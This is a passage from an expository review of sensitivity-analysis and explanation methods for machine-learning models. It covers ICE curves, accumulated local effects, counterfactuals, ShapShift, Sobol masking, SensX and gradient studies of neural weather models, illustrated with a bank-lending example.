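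X-VARS compares the model's outputs for pairs of inputs at specified distances, and covers the whole range of inputs, not just the areas near existing cases. Razavi and colleagues reported in their 2026 tribute to Sobol' that X-VARS requires much less computation than SHAP and gives more information about interactions and scale, but they gave no figures. Covering the whole range helps in studying large changes, but the results describe realistic changes only if the method reproduces the correlations between features.

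In *On Robustness of the Explanatory Power of Machine Learning Models*, Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method and used it to ask whether equally accurate models rely on the same inputs. They trained several kinds of model to predict water quality in a pilot-scale pit lake, an experimental version of the lakes that fill old mines, in Canada's Athabasca oil sands region. Panigrahi explains in a tutorial that conventional simulators are hard to build there because scientists have a limited understanding of the water's chemistry.

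Models based on decision trees, neural networks and kernels (which predict from similarity to known cases) predicted about equally well but appeared to use different information in the data. For some models, the apparent importance of the inputs changed even with small design changes, such as a different random seed (which sets the random choices made in training) or a different split between training and test data. An explanation of one accurate model is therefore weak evidence about what drives water quality in the lake. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend analysing an ensemble of models instead.

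Such disagreement can arise with the function g if a dataset records x2 to one decimal place. The wave is zero at all those values, so g and the simpler model x1 make identical predictions for every case, and no test on the recorded data could distinguish them. Yet x2 has no importance in the simpler model, while in g it is more important than x1 for steps below 0.16. For larger steps, x1 is more important in both models.

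## Explaining a specified change in a feature, a decision or a population

Peter's adviser wants to know the effect of a raise of 10,000 a year and doesn't need an average over every possible step. The bank may also have specific questions, such as how the applicants its model approves differ from those it rejects, or why its approval rate rose this year. An analyst who knows which change to explain can measure its effect directly.

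### One curve for each case

An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve plots the model's output for one case as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed at that case's values. Peter's curve for income would show his score at every salary. The effect of the raise is the difference between his scores at the old and new salaries.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these curves to fix a problem with partial dependence, the older plot that averages the output over all N cases at each value of the feature:

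PD(x_i) = (1/N) · Σ f(x_i, other features of case n)

The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, so opposite effects can cancel. In the running example, the ICE curve for x2 is a straight line with slope 3·x3. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 changes the output by +2.4 for a case with x3 = 0.8 and by −2.4 for a case with x3 = −0.8. The rising and falling lines cancel exactly over the whole input distribution, so the partial dependence curve is flat.

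Goldstein and colleagues produced the same failure in a trained model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which increasing X2 by 1 raises the outcome by 5 if X3 is at least zero and lowers it by 5 otherwise, then fitted boosted decision trees. Partial dependence suggested that X2 had no meaningful effect, but the ICE curves formed a large X.

Goldstein and colleagues also studied a random forest that predicts median home values in areas of Boston. Partial dependence on the share of homes built before 1940 was nearly flat. Because ICE curves start at different heights, they subtracted each curve's value at the lowest share to make the curves easier to compare. The centred curves came to differ by as much as 14% of the range of home values. Colouring them by number of rooms suggested that they diverged because a larger share of old homes tended to raise the prediction where homes had many rooms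 and lower it where they had few.

### A sensitivity score from the curves

A chart of a thousand curves doesn't rank the features. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, turn the curves into a score by taking the standard deviation of the output along each curve, then averaging over the cases. They also report how much the standard deviations differ between cases. For the running example:

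| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the partial dependence curve | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Spread of those standard deviations | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An analyst relying on the first row would discard x2 and x3, which the second row ranks above x1. Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of function that the partial dependence score can't exceed the ICE score. This holds in general, because averaging curves can cancel variation but never add any.

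The ICE score is closely related to the total index. When features are independent, the square of the average plus the square of the spread equals the variance that involves the feature. For x2 this is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, or 75% of the output's variance of 4/3.

The two measures can still rank features differently. On a noise-free version of the simulated function from Goldstein and colleagues, X2 and X3 both have total indices of almost 1, but their ICE scores are 2.9 and 2.5. X2 always changes the output at the same rate, up or down, while the effect of X3 depends on the size of X2. The spread for X2 is zero even though it interacts strongly with X3, because X3 reverses the curve's direction without changing its steepness. A spread of zero therefore doesn't rule out an interaction, so the analyst has to look at the curves.

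With ten features, 1,000 cases and 20 points per curve, these scores take 200,000 model runs, compared with 11,000 for total indices from the same number of cases. For a wind turbine simulator, Palar and colleagues fitted a surrogate model to 2,000 simulations and drew the curves from the surrogate.

### Accumulated local effects

ICE and partial dependence both move a feature across its whole range while the others stay put, so with correlated features they again ask the price model about thirty-square-metre homes with twenty rooms. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed, avoid this by moving each case only a short distance:

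1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the lower end and at the upper end, leaving the other features alone.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

For a smooth function and very narrow intervals, this becomes

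ALE(x_i) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_i | x_i = z ] dz − constant

Each case needs two forward passes, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence needs one pass per case at every point on the curve. That is 25 times as many passes for a curve with 50 points, and 625 times as many for a surface showing two features together. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals to plot how each feature changes a patient's predicted hazard.

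A simpler way to avoid impossible homes is to average the predictions for real homes of similar size. For the price model that adds area and rooms, this average rises by 1.8 for each unit of area, the same slope as in the variance decomposition, because it includes the effect of the extra rooms in larger homes. The ALE curve correctly rises by 1 for each unit of area.

Partial dependence also gives 1 for that formula, because the formula holds even for impossible homes. A trained model might be less reliable for those homes. Apley generated 200 cases in which X1 and X2 were nearly equal, with an outcome of X1 + X2², and fitted a regression tree. The partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values, where they relied on combinations absent from the data, but the ALE curves were close to the truth. When Apley trained neural networks on 50 new datasets with added noise, the ALE curves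 were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were of little use.

ALE still averages over cases, so opposite effects can cancel. In the running example, with independent features, the slopes for x2 average to zero everywhere, and the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. ALE also adds up small changes measured on different cases, so the difference between two distant points on the curve may not match how any single case's prediction would change over that distance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds importance scores on ALE.

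### The effect of one named step

A *forward marginal effect* is the change in output when a case moves by a chosen step h:

FME = f(x + h) − f(x)

The step can change several features at once, and computing the answer takes two forward passes. For Peter, this is the calculation that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended instead of reading his attribution scores. Scholbeck (2024) notes in *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning* that econometricians, psychologists and medical researchers have long used marginal effects to interpret statistical models. They usually compute these effects as slopes. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue against using slopes, because users read them as the effect of a one-unit change, and that reading can be badly wrong if the function is curved.

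Two endpoints don't reveal what happens between them. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a *non-linearity measure*, which compares the output along the path with a straight line between the endpoints:

NLM = 1 − ∫ (output − straight line)² dt / ∫ (output − average output on the path)² dt

A value of 1 means that the output changes at a constant rate, so half the step has half the effect. Below zero, the straight line describes the path worse than a constant would. These are three steps in the running example:

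| Step | Change in output | NLM |
|---|---|---|
| x2 from 0 to 1, with x3 = 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 together from 0 to 1 | 3 | 0.625 |
| x2 and x3 together from −1 to 1 | 0 | −5 |

In the last row the output falls by 3 and then recovers, as it did when Integrated Gradients started from (−1, −1, −1) and gave x2 and x3 no credit. Here the measure indicates that the zero is misleading. It applies only when the features change in proportion, so it doesn't describe a path on which x2 changes first. An analyst can also choose a minimum NLM, such as 0.9, and look for the largest raise over which Peter's score stays that close to linear.

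A large change in a feature can move a case outside the region covered by the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, with an outcome of x² plus noise, and computed the effect of adding 1 to x. The results became erratic for starting points above 4, where adding 1 moved x outside the training range. They suggest making such changes smaller, or excluding cases that start outside the range.

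Averaging these effects over a population can hide them, as the Morris mean hides x2 and x3. Scholbeck and colleagues instead fit a decision tree that groups cases with similar effects. Splitting the running example at x3 = 0 would give average effects of +1.5 and −1.5 for a step of 1. In the Boston data, one extra room raised the predicted median home value by an average of $5,430 overall and $6,790 in a group of 113 areas. Relative to their average, the effects varied less than half as much within that group as in the full data, so the group's average is a better guide for an area in the group.

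### Which features separate the decisions?

If the bank wants to know what distinguishes approved applicants from rejected ones, it can use *Monte Carlo filtering*. The analyst draws N inputs from the input distribution, runs the model on each, and splits the inputs by the decision they lead to. Sensitivity analysts call the inputs that produce the outcome of interest "behavioural" and the others "non-behavioural". The analyst then compares each feature's distribution in the two groups, usually with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

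D_i = max over x of | F_approved(x) − F_rejected(x) |

F(x) is the share of a group whose value for feature i is x or lower. D is 0 if the feature has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the groups' ranges don't overlap.

*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) traces the approach to Spear and Hornberger's 1980 work in environmental science, which became known as regional sensitivity analysis. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, it is especially useful when the output is binary, depends on a threshold or is hard to reduce to one number. The same N runs can be used for every feature, and the inputs can be real applications, which avoids the need to invent unrealistic ones.

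The choice of cut-off can completely change the result. Suppose that a lender uses the running example as its score:

| Rule | Share approved | D for x1 | D for x2 | D for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if f is above 2 | 4.6% | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Approve if f is above 0 | 50% | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, approved cases have values of x2 and x3 far from zero, which the comparison detects. Under the second, exactly half of the cases are approved at every value of x2, so the distribution of x2 is identical in the two groups. Yet the decision is largely determined by x2 and x3, which have the same sign in 78% of approved cases and only 22% of rejected ones. Comparing features one at a time can't reveal this, but comparing the product x2·x3 between the groups would.

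Rare decisions also need large samples. With the first rule, 1,000 runs produce only about 46 approvals. A feature with no effect would then get a distance above 0.21 about 5% of the time, which makes a true distance of 0.26 hard to distinguish from chance.

*Inverting Regional Sensitivity Analysis to reveal sensitive model behaviors* (2022) describes extensions that handle rare outcomes and interactions, and versions that sort complex outputs into several typical behaviours instead of two groups. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis* criticizes most users for treating the method as a general measure of sensitivity and choosing the split more or less arbitrarily. As the table shows, the scores then depend as much on the split as on the model.

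### The smallest change that flips one case

Monte Carlo filtering could tell the bank that approved applicants tend to earn more, but it wouldn't tell Peter how much more he needs. A *counterfactual explanation* does. In their 2023 position paper, Scholbeck and colleagues define it as the smallest change in a case's features that produces a target prediction. In symbols, the analyst looks for the x′ that solves

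minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ cut-off

This reverses the forward marginal effect, which starts with a change and finds the output. Searching for the change usually takes more forward passes than finding the output for a known change.

In the running example, suppose that a rejected case at the centre needs a score of 2. Changing one feature is not enough, because x1 adds at most 1 and changing x2 or x3 alone doesn't affect the score. The smallest sufficient change, measured by straight-line distance, raises x1 to 0.33 and both x2 and x3 to 0.75. Lowering x2 and x3 to −0.75 instead, with the same change to x1, works equally well. An applicant who received only the first explanation might think that x2 had to go up, although lowering it would also work if x3 fell too.

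Which change is smallest also depends on how the analyst weighs features against each other. There is no obvious way to compare a change of 10,000 in income with one missed payment, and the applicant cannot control some features, such as age.

The smallest change that works may also stop working if the feature moves a little further. The function g from the previous section, x1 + 0.2·sin(10π·x2), has a small, rapid wave in x2. If a case at the centre needs a score of 0.15, the smallest change moves x2 by about 0.03 and barely changes x1. If x2 moved by 0.1, the wave would return to zero and the case would fail again. Before telling Peter that 10,000 is enough, his adviser should therefore use his ICE curve for income to check that the model still approves him at somewhat higher incomes.

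### Dividing a change in the average prediction

Suppose a bank's approval rate rises from one year to the next although its model hasn't changed. The applicants must be different, and the bank may want to know which differences affected the rate. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of the population. It describes that make-up by proportions within groups, such as the share of applicants who have a job, or the share of those with a job who earn less than $50,000. The splits of a decision tree define the groups.

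Suppose a model approves 10% of applicants without a job, 40% of those with a job and a low income, and 90% of those with a job and a high income. Between two years, the share of applicants with a job rises from 60% to 70%, and among those with a job, the share with a high income rises from 50% to 60%. The approval rate therefore rises from 43% to 52%. Changing employment first adds 5.5 percentage points, and then changing income adds 3.5. In the other order, income adds 3 and employment adds 6. ShapShift averages over the orders with the Shapley formula, so it attributes 5.75 points of the rise to employment and 3.25 to income.

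Bewley and colleagues use proportions within groups because each can change independently. If the factors were each group's share of the whole population, raising one would force others down, and the analyst would have to choose which. In one of their examples, using population shares credited a group whose share had not changed.

For a single decision tree, the proportions at the splits explain the whole change. Other models need an extra term for changes inside the groups, such as a fall in debt among job-holders with high incomes. Bewley and colleagues report this term as the unexplained part. For a forest of trees, they repeat the analysis with each tree and keep the one that leaves the least unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change, depending on the tree.

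For neural networks, the method fits a surrogate tree, choosing splits that make the network's average output within each group as similar as possible in the two populations. On diabetes data, this left 8.1% unexplained, compared with 73% for a surrogate tree grown in the usual way.

Their largest test used US census data from 2014 to 2018. The models predicted employment, income, health insurance, moving home or commuting time. Each of the 250 shifts was between two random combinations of state and year. With only seven proportions per explanation, the average unexplained part was below 6% for every type of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, but it was much larger for some shifts.

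To check the scores, Bewley and colleagues reweighted the data to change one proportion at a time and measured the effect on the average prediction. The measured effects had a median correlation with the scores above 0.998. Two methods adapted from earlier work, which match cases from the two populations, reached 0.875 and 0.755 on neural networks. Their test moved cases instead of reweighting them, so the comparison isn't exact.

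The unexplained part can be small even when much has changed inside the groups, because a rise in one group can offset a fall in another. Bewley and colleagues considered scoring each group's change separately, which would reveal these offsetting changes, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

### When only the dependence changes

A population can change even when the distribution of each feature stays the same. In the running example, suppose x3 becomes equal to x2 in every case. Both features are still uniform between −1 and 1, so checking each feature separately would not reveal the change. But the product x2·x3 is now x2², which is never negative, and the average output rises from 0 to 1.

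Partial dependence for x2 stays flat, because it combines each value of x2 with all values of x3, as if the two were still independent. The accumulated local effect changes. Among cases with x2 = z, x3 is also z, so the slope for x2 is 3z. Adding up these slopes gives

ALE(x2) = 1.5·x2² − 0.5

The curve for x3 has the same shape. Moving both features from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3, and each ALE curve rises by half of that. Apley discusses a similar product of two correlated features and doubts that either type of curve means much by itself when the interaction is so strong. But the ALE curve is more useful to someone who wants to know how outputs vary across the new population, since it at least shows that cases at the extremes now score higher.

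ShapShift can describe this change if its tree splits on the signs of both features. Half the cases still have positive x2, but among those, the share with positive x3 rises from 50% to 100%, while among cases with negative x2 it falls from 50% to 0%. If the average output in each group is held at its original value, these two changes raise the overall average from 0 to 0.75. The other 0.25 comes from changes inside the groups, which smaller groups would partly capture.

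That tree is harder to find because the surrogate is built one split at a time, and here no first split on any feature brings the two populations' average outputs closer together within the groups. Splitting first on x2 or x3 therefore scores no better than splitting on x1. Few real shifts change only the dependence between features, but an analyst who suspects such a change should check pairs of features directly.

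### Monitoring shifts in attributions

A lender may wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay, so it can't quickly check whether its model is still accurate. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes watching for *explanation shift*, a difference between the feature attributions on the training data and on new data. The thesis reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than a shift in the data distribution.

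The dependence shift shows why monitoring SHAP scores can work. With the original input distribution as background, the SHAP score for x2 is 1.5·x2·x3. Before the shift, this score is positive as often as negative and averages zero. After the shift, it is 1.5·x2², which is never negative and averages 0.5, as does the score for x3. The monitor would raise an alarm and identify the two features responsible. If a feature that the model ignores shifts by itself, the data change but the SHAP scores with marginal filling don't, so the bank avoids a false alarm.

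The analyst has to keep the old background for this comparison. If the new population also served as the background, the scores would again average zero by completeness. Their distribution would still have a different shape, but a monitor that tracked only averages would miss the shift.

An alarm can sound even when the model is still accurate for the new applicants. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm, because attributions depend only on the model and its inputs. If a recession made the same kinds of applicants less likely to repay, every score would stay the same while the bank's losses grew.

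## Global sensitivity methods applied to neural networks

Most of the global methods in the earlier sections come from work on simulators with at most a few dozen inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and nobody can write down the distribution of all the photographs a classifier might be given. Researchers who apply these methods to neural networks therefore usually group features together or study altered versions of one input instead of the whole input distribution.

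### Sobol indices for a single photograph

Fel and colleagues did both in 2021. They laid an 11 by 11 grid over a photograph and gave each of the 121 cells a mask value m between 0 and 1, which fades the cell's pixels towards a baseline colour such as black:

masked pixel = m·pixel + (1 − m)·baseline

Fel and colleagues treated the mask values, one for each of the photograph's 121 cells, as the features and the network's score for one label as the output. They drew two tables of 32 rows of mask values, swapped columns between them, and applied Jansen's formula to get each cell's total index, which is its attribution. This took 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes per photograph.

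These are true Sobol indices, but they explain the model only locally, because every input in the analysis is a masked version of the same photograph. In the running example, if masks fade each feature towards zero, the total indices at (1, 1, 1) are (0.16, 0.48, 0.48). At (1, 0, 0) they are (1, 0, 0), because fading a zero changes nothing. At the centre they are undefined, because the output never varies. Over the whole input distribution, the total indices are (0.25, 0.75, 0.75).

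To test the scores, Fel and colleagues used the *deletion* benchmark on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It turns pixels grey, starting with those that have the highest scores, and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
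| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |

The Sobol scores beat RISE on all four networks, but Integrated Gradients beat the Sobol scores on three. On EfficientNet, RISE and a random order scored almost the same. Occlusion did worse than a random order on all four networks, which is odd because it came first in the same paper's tests on text.

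The *pointing game* measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. With a ResNet50 network on the Pascal VOC photographs, the rate was 90.4% for Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's internal activations, 89.6% for the Sobol scores, 86.4% for RISE and 72.3% for the plain gradient. Always choosing the centre of the picture scored 69.6%.

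The Sobol method took 6.4 seconds per explanation on a graphics card of the time, compared with 13.2 for RISE, 0.03 for the gradient and 0.015 for Grad-CAM. Someone with access to the network's internals would therefore have gained little from the Sobol method on these benchmarks, at 200 to 400 times the running time. The method is most useful when the analyst can only query the model.

Fel and colleagues also checked how quickly the scores settle. After 1,000 forward passes, the ranking of cells had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000, while RISE reached 0.65. Each method was compared with its own 10,000-pass ranking, so these correlations measure stability, not accuracy. With 492 passes, the deletion score on ResNet50V2 worsened from 0.121 to 0.151, which is still far better than random.

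Total indices have no sign, so they don't show whether a region raises or lowers a class score. This can be a problem in a photograph of several objects, where hiding a cat may change the score for "dog" more than hiding part of the dog does. Fel and colleagues tried giving each index the sign of the cell's occlusion score. This raised the pointing-game result on Pascal VOC from 87.7% to 89.8% for VGG16, but lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% for ResNet50.

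### Why leaving out one word did better

For text, Fel and colleagues rounded the masks so that each word was either present or absent. They explained 1,000 sentences from film reviews, then deleted up to 20 words from each in order of importance. Lower scores are again better:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol total index with sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
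| Sobol total index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Simple omission did better on both networks. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the masks, which removed half of the words on average and so often removed the few that carried the reviewer's opinion. When they removed far fewer words at a time, the score for BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as omission. The difference came from the perturbation scale, because Sobol indices computed on sentences missing half their words describe how the network responds to such sentences.

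None of these tests measures whether the scores predict the effect of a realistic large change, such as moving the dog to a beach or rewriting the review. The deletion benchmark greys out pixels, much as the masks do, and Han and colleagues found that such benchmarks favour methods based on the same kind of change. The pointing game compares the scores with people's idea of where the object is. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, accurate scores should highlight the water and therefore fail this test.

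Fel, the lead researcher, later became more sceptical about heat maps in general. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods helped real users to spot biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. One possible reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence the network's output but not which features the network detects there. The thesis also develops CRAFT, a method that extracts the concepts a network uses and scores those instead of pixels.

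*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) replaces masks with image augmentations, the alterations that developers use to add variety to training data. These include changes in geometry, colour and blur, which are much closer to what a camera might produce than a grid of grey squares is. The features are the augmentation settings, so there are only a few, and they all vary at once. Sobol indices and Shapley effects divide the variance of each unit's activation among the augmentations.

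To check their results, Kharyuk and colleagues disabled activations that the indices had marked as sensitive to a given augmentation, then looked for a shift in the network's predictions towards the classes their analysis had linked to that augmentation. This tests the indices by intervening in the network, although disabling activations is a different kind of change from darkening an input photograph.

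### Morris walks that start from one case

SensX, a method by Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, adapts Morris screening to a single prediction. Morris's paths start at random points, but those of SensX all start at the case being explained. Each path heads for a random endpoint, changing one feature at a time in random order until every feature has its new value. A feature's score is the average of

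| change in output | / | change in feature |

over many paths. The earlier preprint, *Sensitivity based model agnostic scalable explanations of deep learning* (2025), describes how the method decides how far from the case the endpoints may lie:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The preprint uses the smallest and largest values in the training data.
2. For a width δ between 0 and 1, let each feature move up or down by at most δ times its full range, without crossing its limits.
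3. Draw 1,000 random inputs from that region and record the model's median output.
4. Repeat for 50 widths from 0.02 to 1, and choose the width beyond which the median hardly changes any more. By default, "hardly" means by less than 10% of the output's range.

If the median never changes, SensX is not valid for that case. Otherwise, it gives the analyst a region wide enough to change the prediction substantially, with no need to choose a baseline.

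In the running example, paths over the full range give scores of (1, 0.75, 0.75) at the centre. These scores reflect the interaction because x2 has an effect whenever x3 has already moved, which happens in half of the orders. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP all missed it. However, the rule for choosing the width would stop the analysis before it began. The interaction raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the median output stays at zero however wide the region around the centre is. A rule based on the spread of the outputs would avoid this problem.

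The rule also sets the perturbation scale by the model's behaviour rather than by which changes are likely. For Peter, SensX would look for the region where the bank's score stops changing, which could be much wider than a raise of 10,000.

### Tests of SensX

The clearest test used synthetic data in which the relevant features differ from case to case. In one such dataset from the preprint, which has ten features, the label depends on features one to four when the tenth is near 3 and on features five to eight when it is near −3. Five features are therefore relevant in each case, including the tenth. An explanation passes if its two top-ranked features are both relevant. Aggarwal and colleagues report that SensX passed in 95% of cases, compared with 58% for the best version of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients. Random guessing would pass in 22%.

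A test on synthetic data is better evidence than a masking benchmark, because the formula that generated the data determines which features matter. However, a network trained on that data could have learned a different rule. The test also doesn't measure how much the output changes when those features change.

The preprint's second test used a vision transformer trained to recognise smiling faces. This type of network processes a picture as a series of square patches. The input had 150,528 features, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The preprint reports that SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory, while SensX needed at most 10 gigabytes and seven minutes per path on an A100 graphics card.

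In one photograph, the highest scores were around the mouth. Randomly changing the 1,514 highest-scoring features, or 1% of the total, was enough to bring the network's confidence that the person was smiling below 50%. For a second network, which detects glasses, it took 38,579 features, or 26%. The maps also showed a faint grid that matched the borders and centres of the transformer's patches, which suggests that the architecture gives some pixels extra weight because of their position.

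SensX changes every pixel independently, so the altered faces look covered in static. A drop in confidence shows that the network depends on those pixels, but it reveals little about how the network responds when a person turns their head or stops smiling. The preprint defends independent changes on the grounds that the aim is to find the relationships the model has learned between features, but the changes are still unrealistic.

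Two biological applications have the same limitation. In one, networks identified 21 types of lung cell from the activity of 56,239 genes. For all but one type, changing the 284 highest-ranked genes (0.5% of the total) by 10% to 25% of their range usually lowered the network's confidence below 50%. Aggarwal and colleagues report in the published version that SensX did better than its competitors on a similar test.

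The other was a system of several linked modules for spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a slice of tissue. Neither KernelSHAP nor Integrated Gradients could be applied to the whole system. SensX showed that the system was biased towards weakly stained areas and that its output depended partly on a grid left by the image preprocessing. This may be the most valuable of the four results for users, because a laboratory could remove the grid, rerun the system and see whether the output changes.

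### Analyses over the whole input range

Van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, ran a global analysis on a convolutional network that predicted a plant trait from 27,205 genetic markers. They simulated 1,000 plants with these markers spread over five chromosomes. Twenty of the markers, some of them interacting, determined the trait. They trained the network on 80% of the plants and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

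They chose Morris's method for this partly because it had done well in an earlier comparison in the same paper. On random linear functions with up to 8,192 features, Morris's method and linear regression ranked features best from few samples. Linear regression had an obvious advantage on linear functions, and because those functions contain no interactions, the comparison could not show which methods work well when features interact.

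Each marker could take the value 0, 1 or 2. Ten Morris paths through all the markers took 272,060 forward passes. Changing neighbouring markers together in groups of 200 cut this to 1,390 and gave consistent results. All the major peaks in the scores included markers that truly affected the trait, and the highest peaks were where those markers were most densely packed. But some of the twenty markers that affected the trait got low scores.

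The misses have at least two possible explanations. The method may have overlooked markers that the network used, or the network may never have learned to use them. Plants inherit neighbouring markers together, so a network can predict the trait almost as well from a marker's neighbour. Van Stein and colleagues knew which markers drove the simulated trait but not which ones drove the network, so their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

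They also tried forming groups from strongly correlated neighbours. With 11 groups, one appeared relevant even though it contained none of the twenty markers. With 38 groups, every group that appeared relevant contained at least one of them. Larger groups tended to get higher scores simply because more markers moved at once.

Each Morris step in this study replaces one genetic variant with another, which is a real and fairly large change. But Morris's method sets each marker independently of its neighbours, so the network predicted traits for plants that ordinary breeding would almost never produce.

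Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied Sobol indices to a much smaller network. It had ten hidden units and predicted diabetes from eight features, with 82.5% accuracy on 200 test patients. The indices converged as the sample increased from 128 to 65,536 points. Glucose, body mass index and age ranked as the most important features.

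To check the ranking, they retrained the network on four features at a time. It was about 80% accurate with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and about 69% accurate with the other four. This supports the ranking as a guide to which measurements to collect, but, as with retraining on masked images, it is weaker evidence about the original network. The 69% is also hard to judge without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the more common diagnosis. Several of the patient records they print list an insulin level of zero, which probably stands for a missing measurement, so part of the range of insulin values may not be real.

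Miao and Matveev considered the same analysis practically impossible for VGG-16, an image network they trained on pictures with 3,072 input values each. They slightly changed individual pixels instead, and admitted that they could draw few firm conclusions from the resulting maps.

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A review of global sensitivity analysis methods*, applied global methods to a small image network that read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They ranked the 784 pixels with several methods and measured the network's accuracy when it was given only the highest-ranked ones. Morris's scores and the Sobol total index did best. With only 84 pixels, Morris's method kept the most accuracy, though still less than 80%. This is another masking benchmark, and it favours methods that find a small sufficient set of pixels.

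### Weather models and changes to the starting state

Neural weather models allow a more demanding test. Their input is the state of the atmosphere, and forecasters care a great deal about how errors in that state affect the forecast. For physical simulators, they compute the slopes of the forecast with respect to that state using a separate program called an *adjoint model*. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that backpropagating through a trained network to its input also computes these slopes.

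These slopes become less dependable as the forecast gets longer. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) measures this for an intervention applied in five bands, each with an adjustable strength. Starting from twelve states of the same simulation, a week apart, the researchers computed how the outcome would respond to each band:

| Length of simulation | Typical angle between one gradient and the average | Starting states with a negative slope for at least one band |
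|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.5° | 0 of 12 |
| 14 days | 9.0° | 0 of 12 |
| 28 days | 41° | 8 of 12 |

For up to two weeks, the gradient from one starting state was a good guide to the gradients from the others. At four weeks, most starting states gave at least one band a negative slope, although every slope had been positive over the shorter periods. At an angle of 41°, a small step along the gradient from one state still achieves about three quarters of the best possible average improvement, but the sign of the slope for an individual band is no longer reliable. The twelve starting states come from the model's own weather, so the differences between them are large and realistic.

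*Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) averages the absolute slopes of the forecast error over several years of weather. This is the mean absolute slope from the section on Morris screening, but calculated at real atmospheric states, which preserves the correlations between temperature, pressure and wind.

A network can forecast well and still have the wrong gradients. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing a network's gradients with those from a physical model's adjoint throughout the period before the event of interest. It measures how much they differ in size and direction. Because this method compares gradients, it tests the network's physics but not its response to large input changes.

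*Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes a one-at-a-time experiment on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural weather model. For 64 dates, the researchers altered the starting state at each of the 37 atmospheric levels in turn by blending in the model's own earlier forecast for that level, scaled to a standard size of error. They compared each new five-day forecast with the original and reran the unaltered forecast to measure random variation, which took about 2,500 forecasts in total. The changes resemble errors the model makes, but like other one-at-a-time designs, this one misses interactions between levels.

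*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) combines gradients with full reruns. The researchers ran GraphCast, traced the gradients of its error back through every six-hour step, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and ran the model again from there. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses a similar approach to find starting states that would have made the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave even more extreme. It uses NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network.

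The procedure runs a forecast from every adjusted state, so the final result is the model's actual response rather than an extrapolation. This does not show that the first gradient was accurate for the whole change, because the procedure computes a new gradient after each adjustment. The adjusted state may also be unrealistic. In the GraphCast study, the adjustments sometimes made humidity slightly negative, and the researchers had to reset those values to zero, with negligible effect on the results. More seriously, an adjustment may improve the forecast by compensating for the model's own faults. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the same kind of optimisation to distinguish errors in the starting state from errors in the model.

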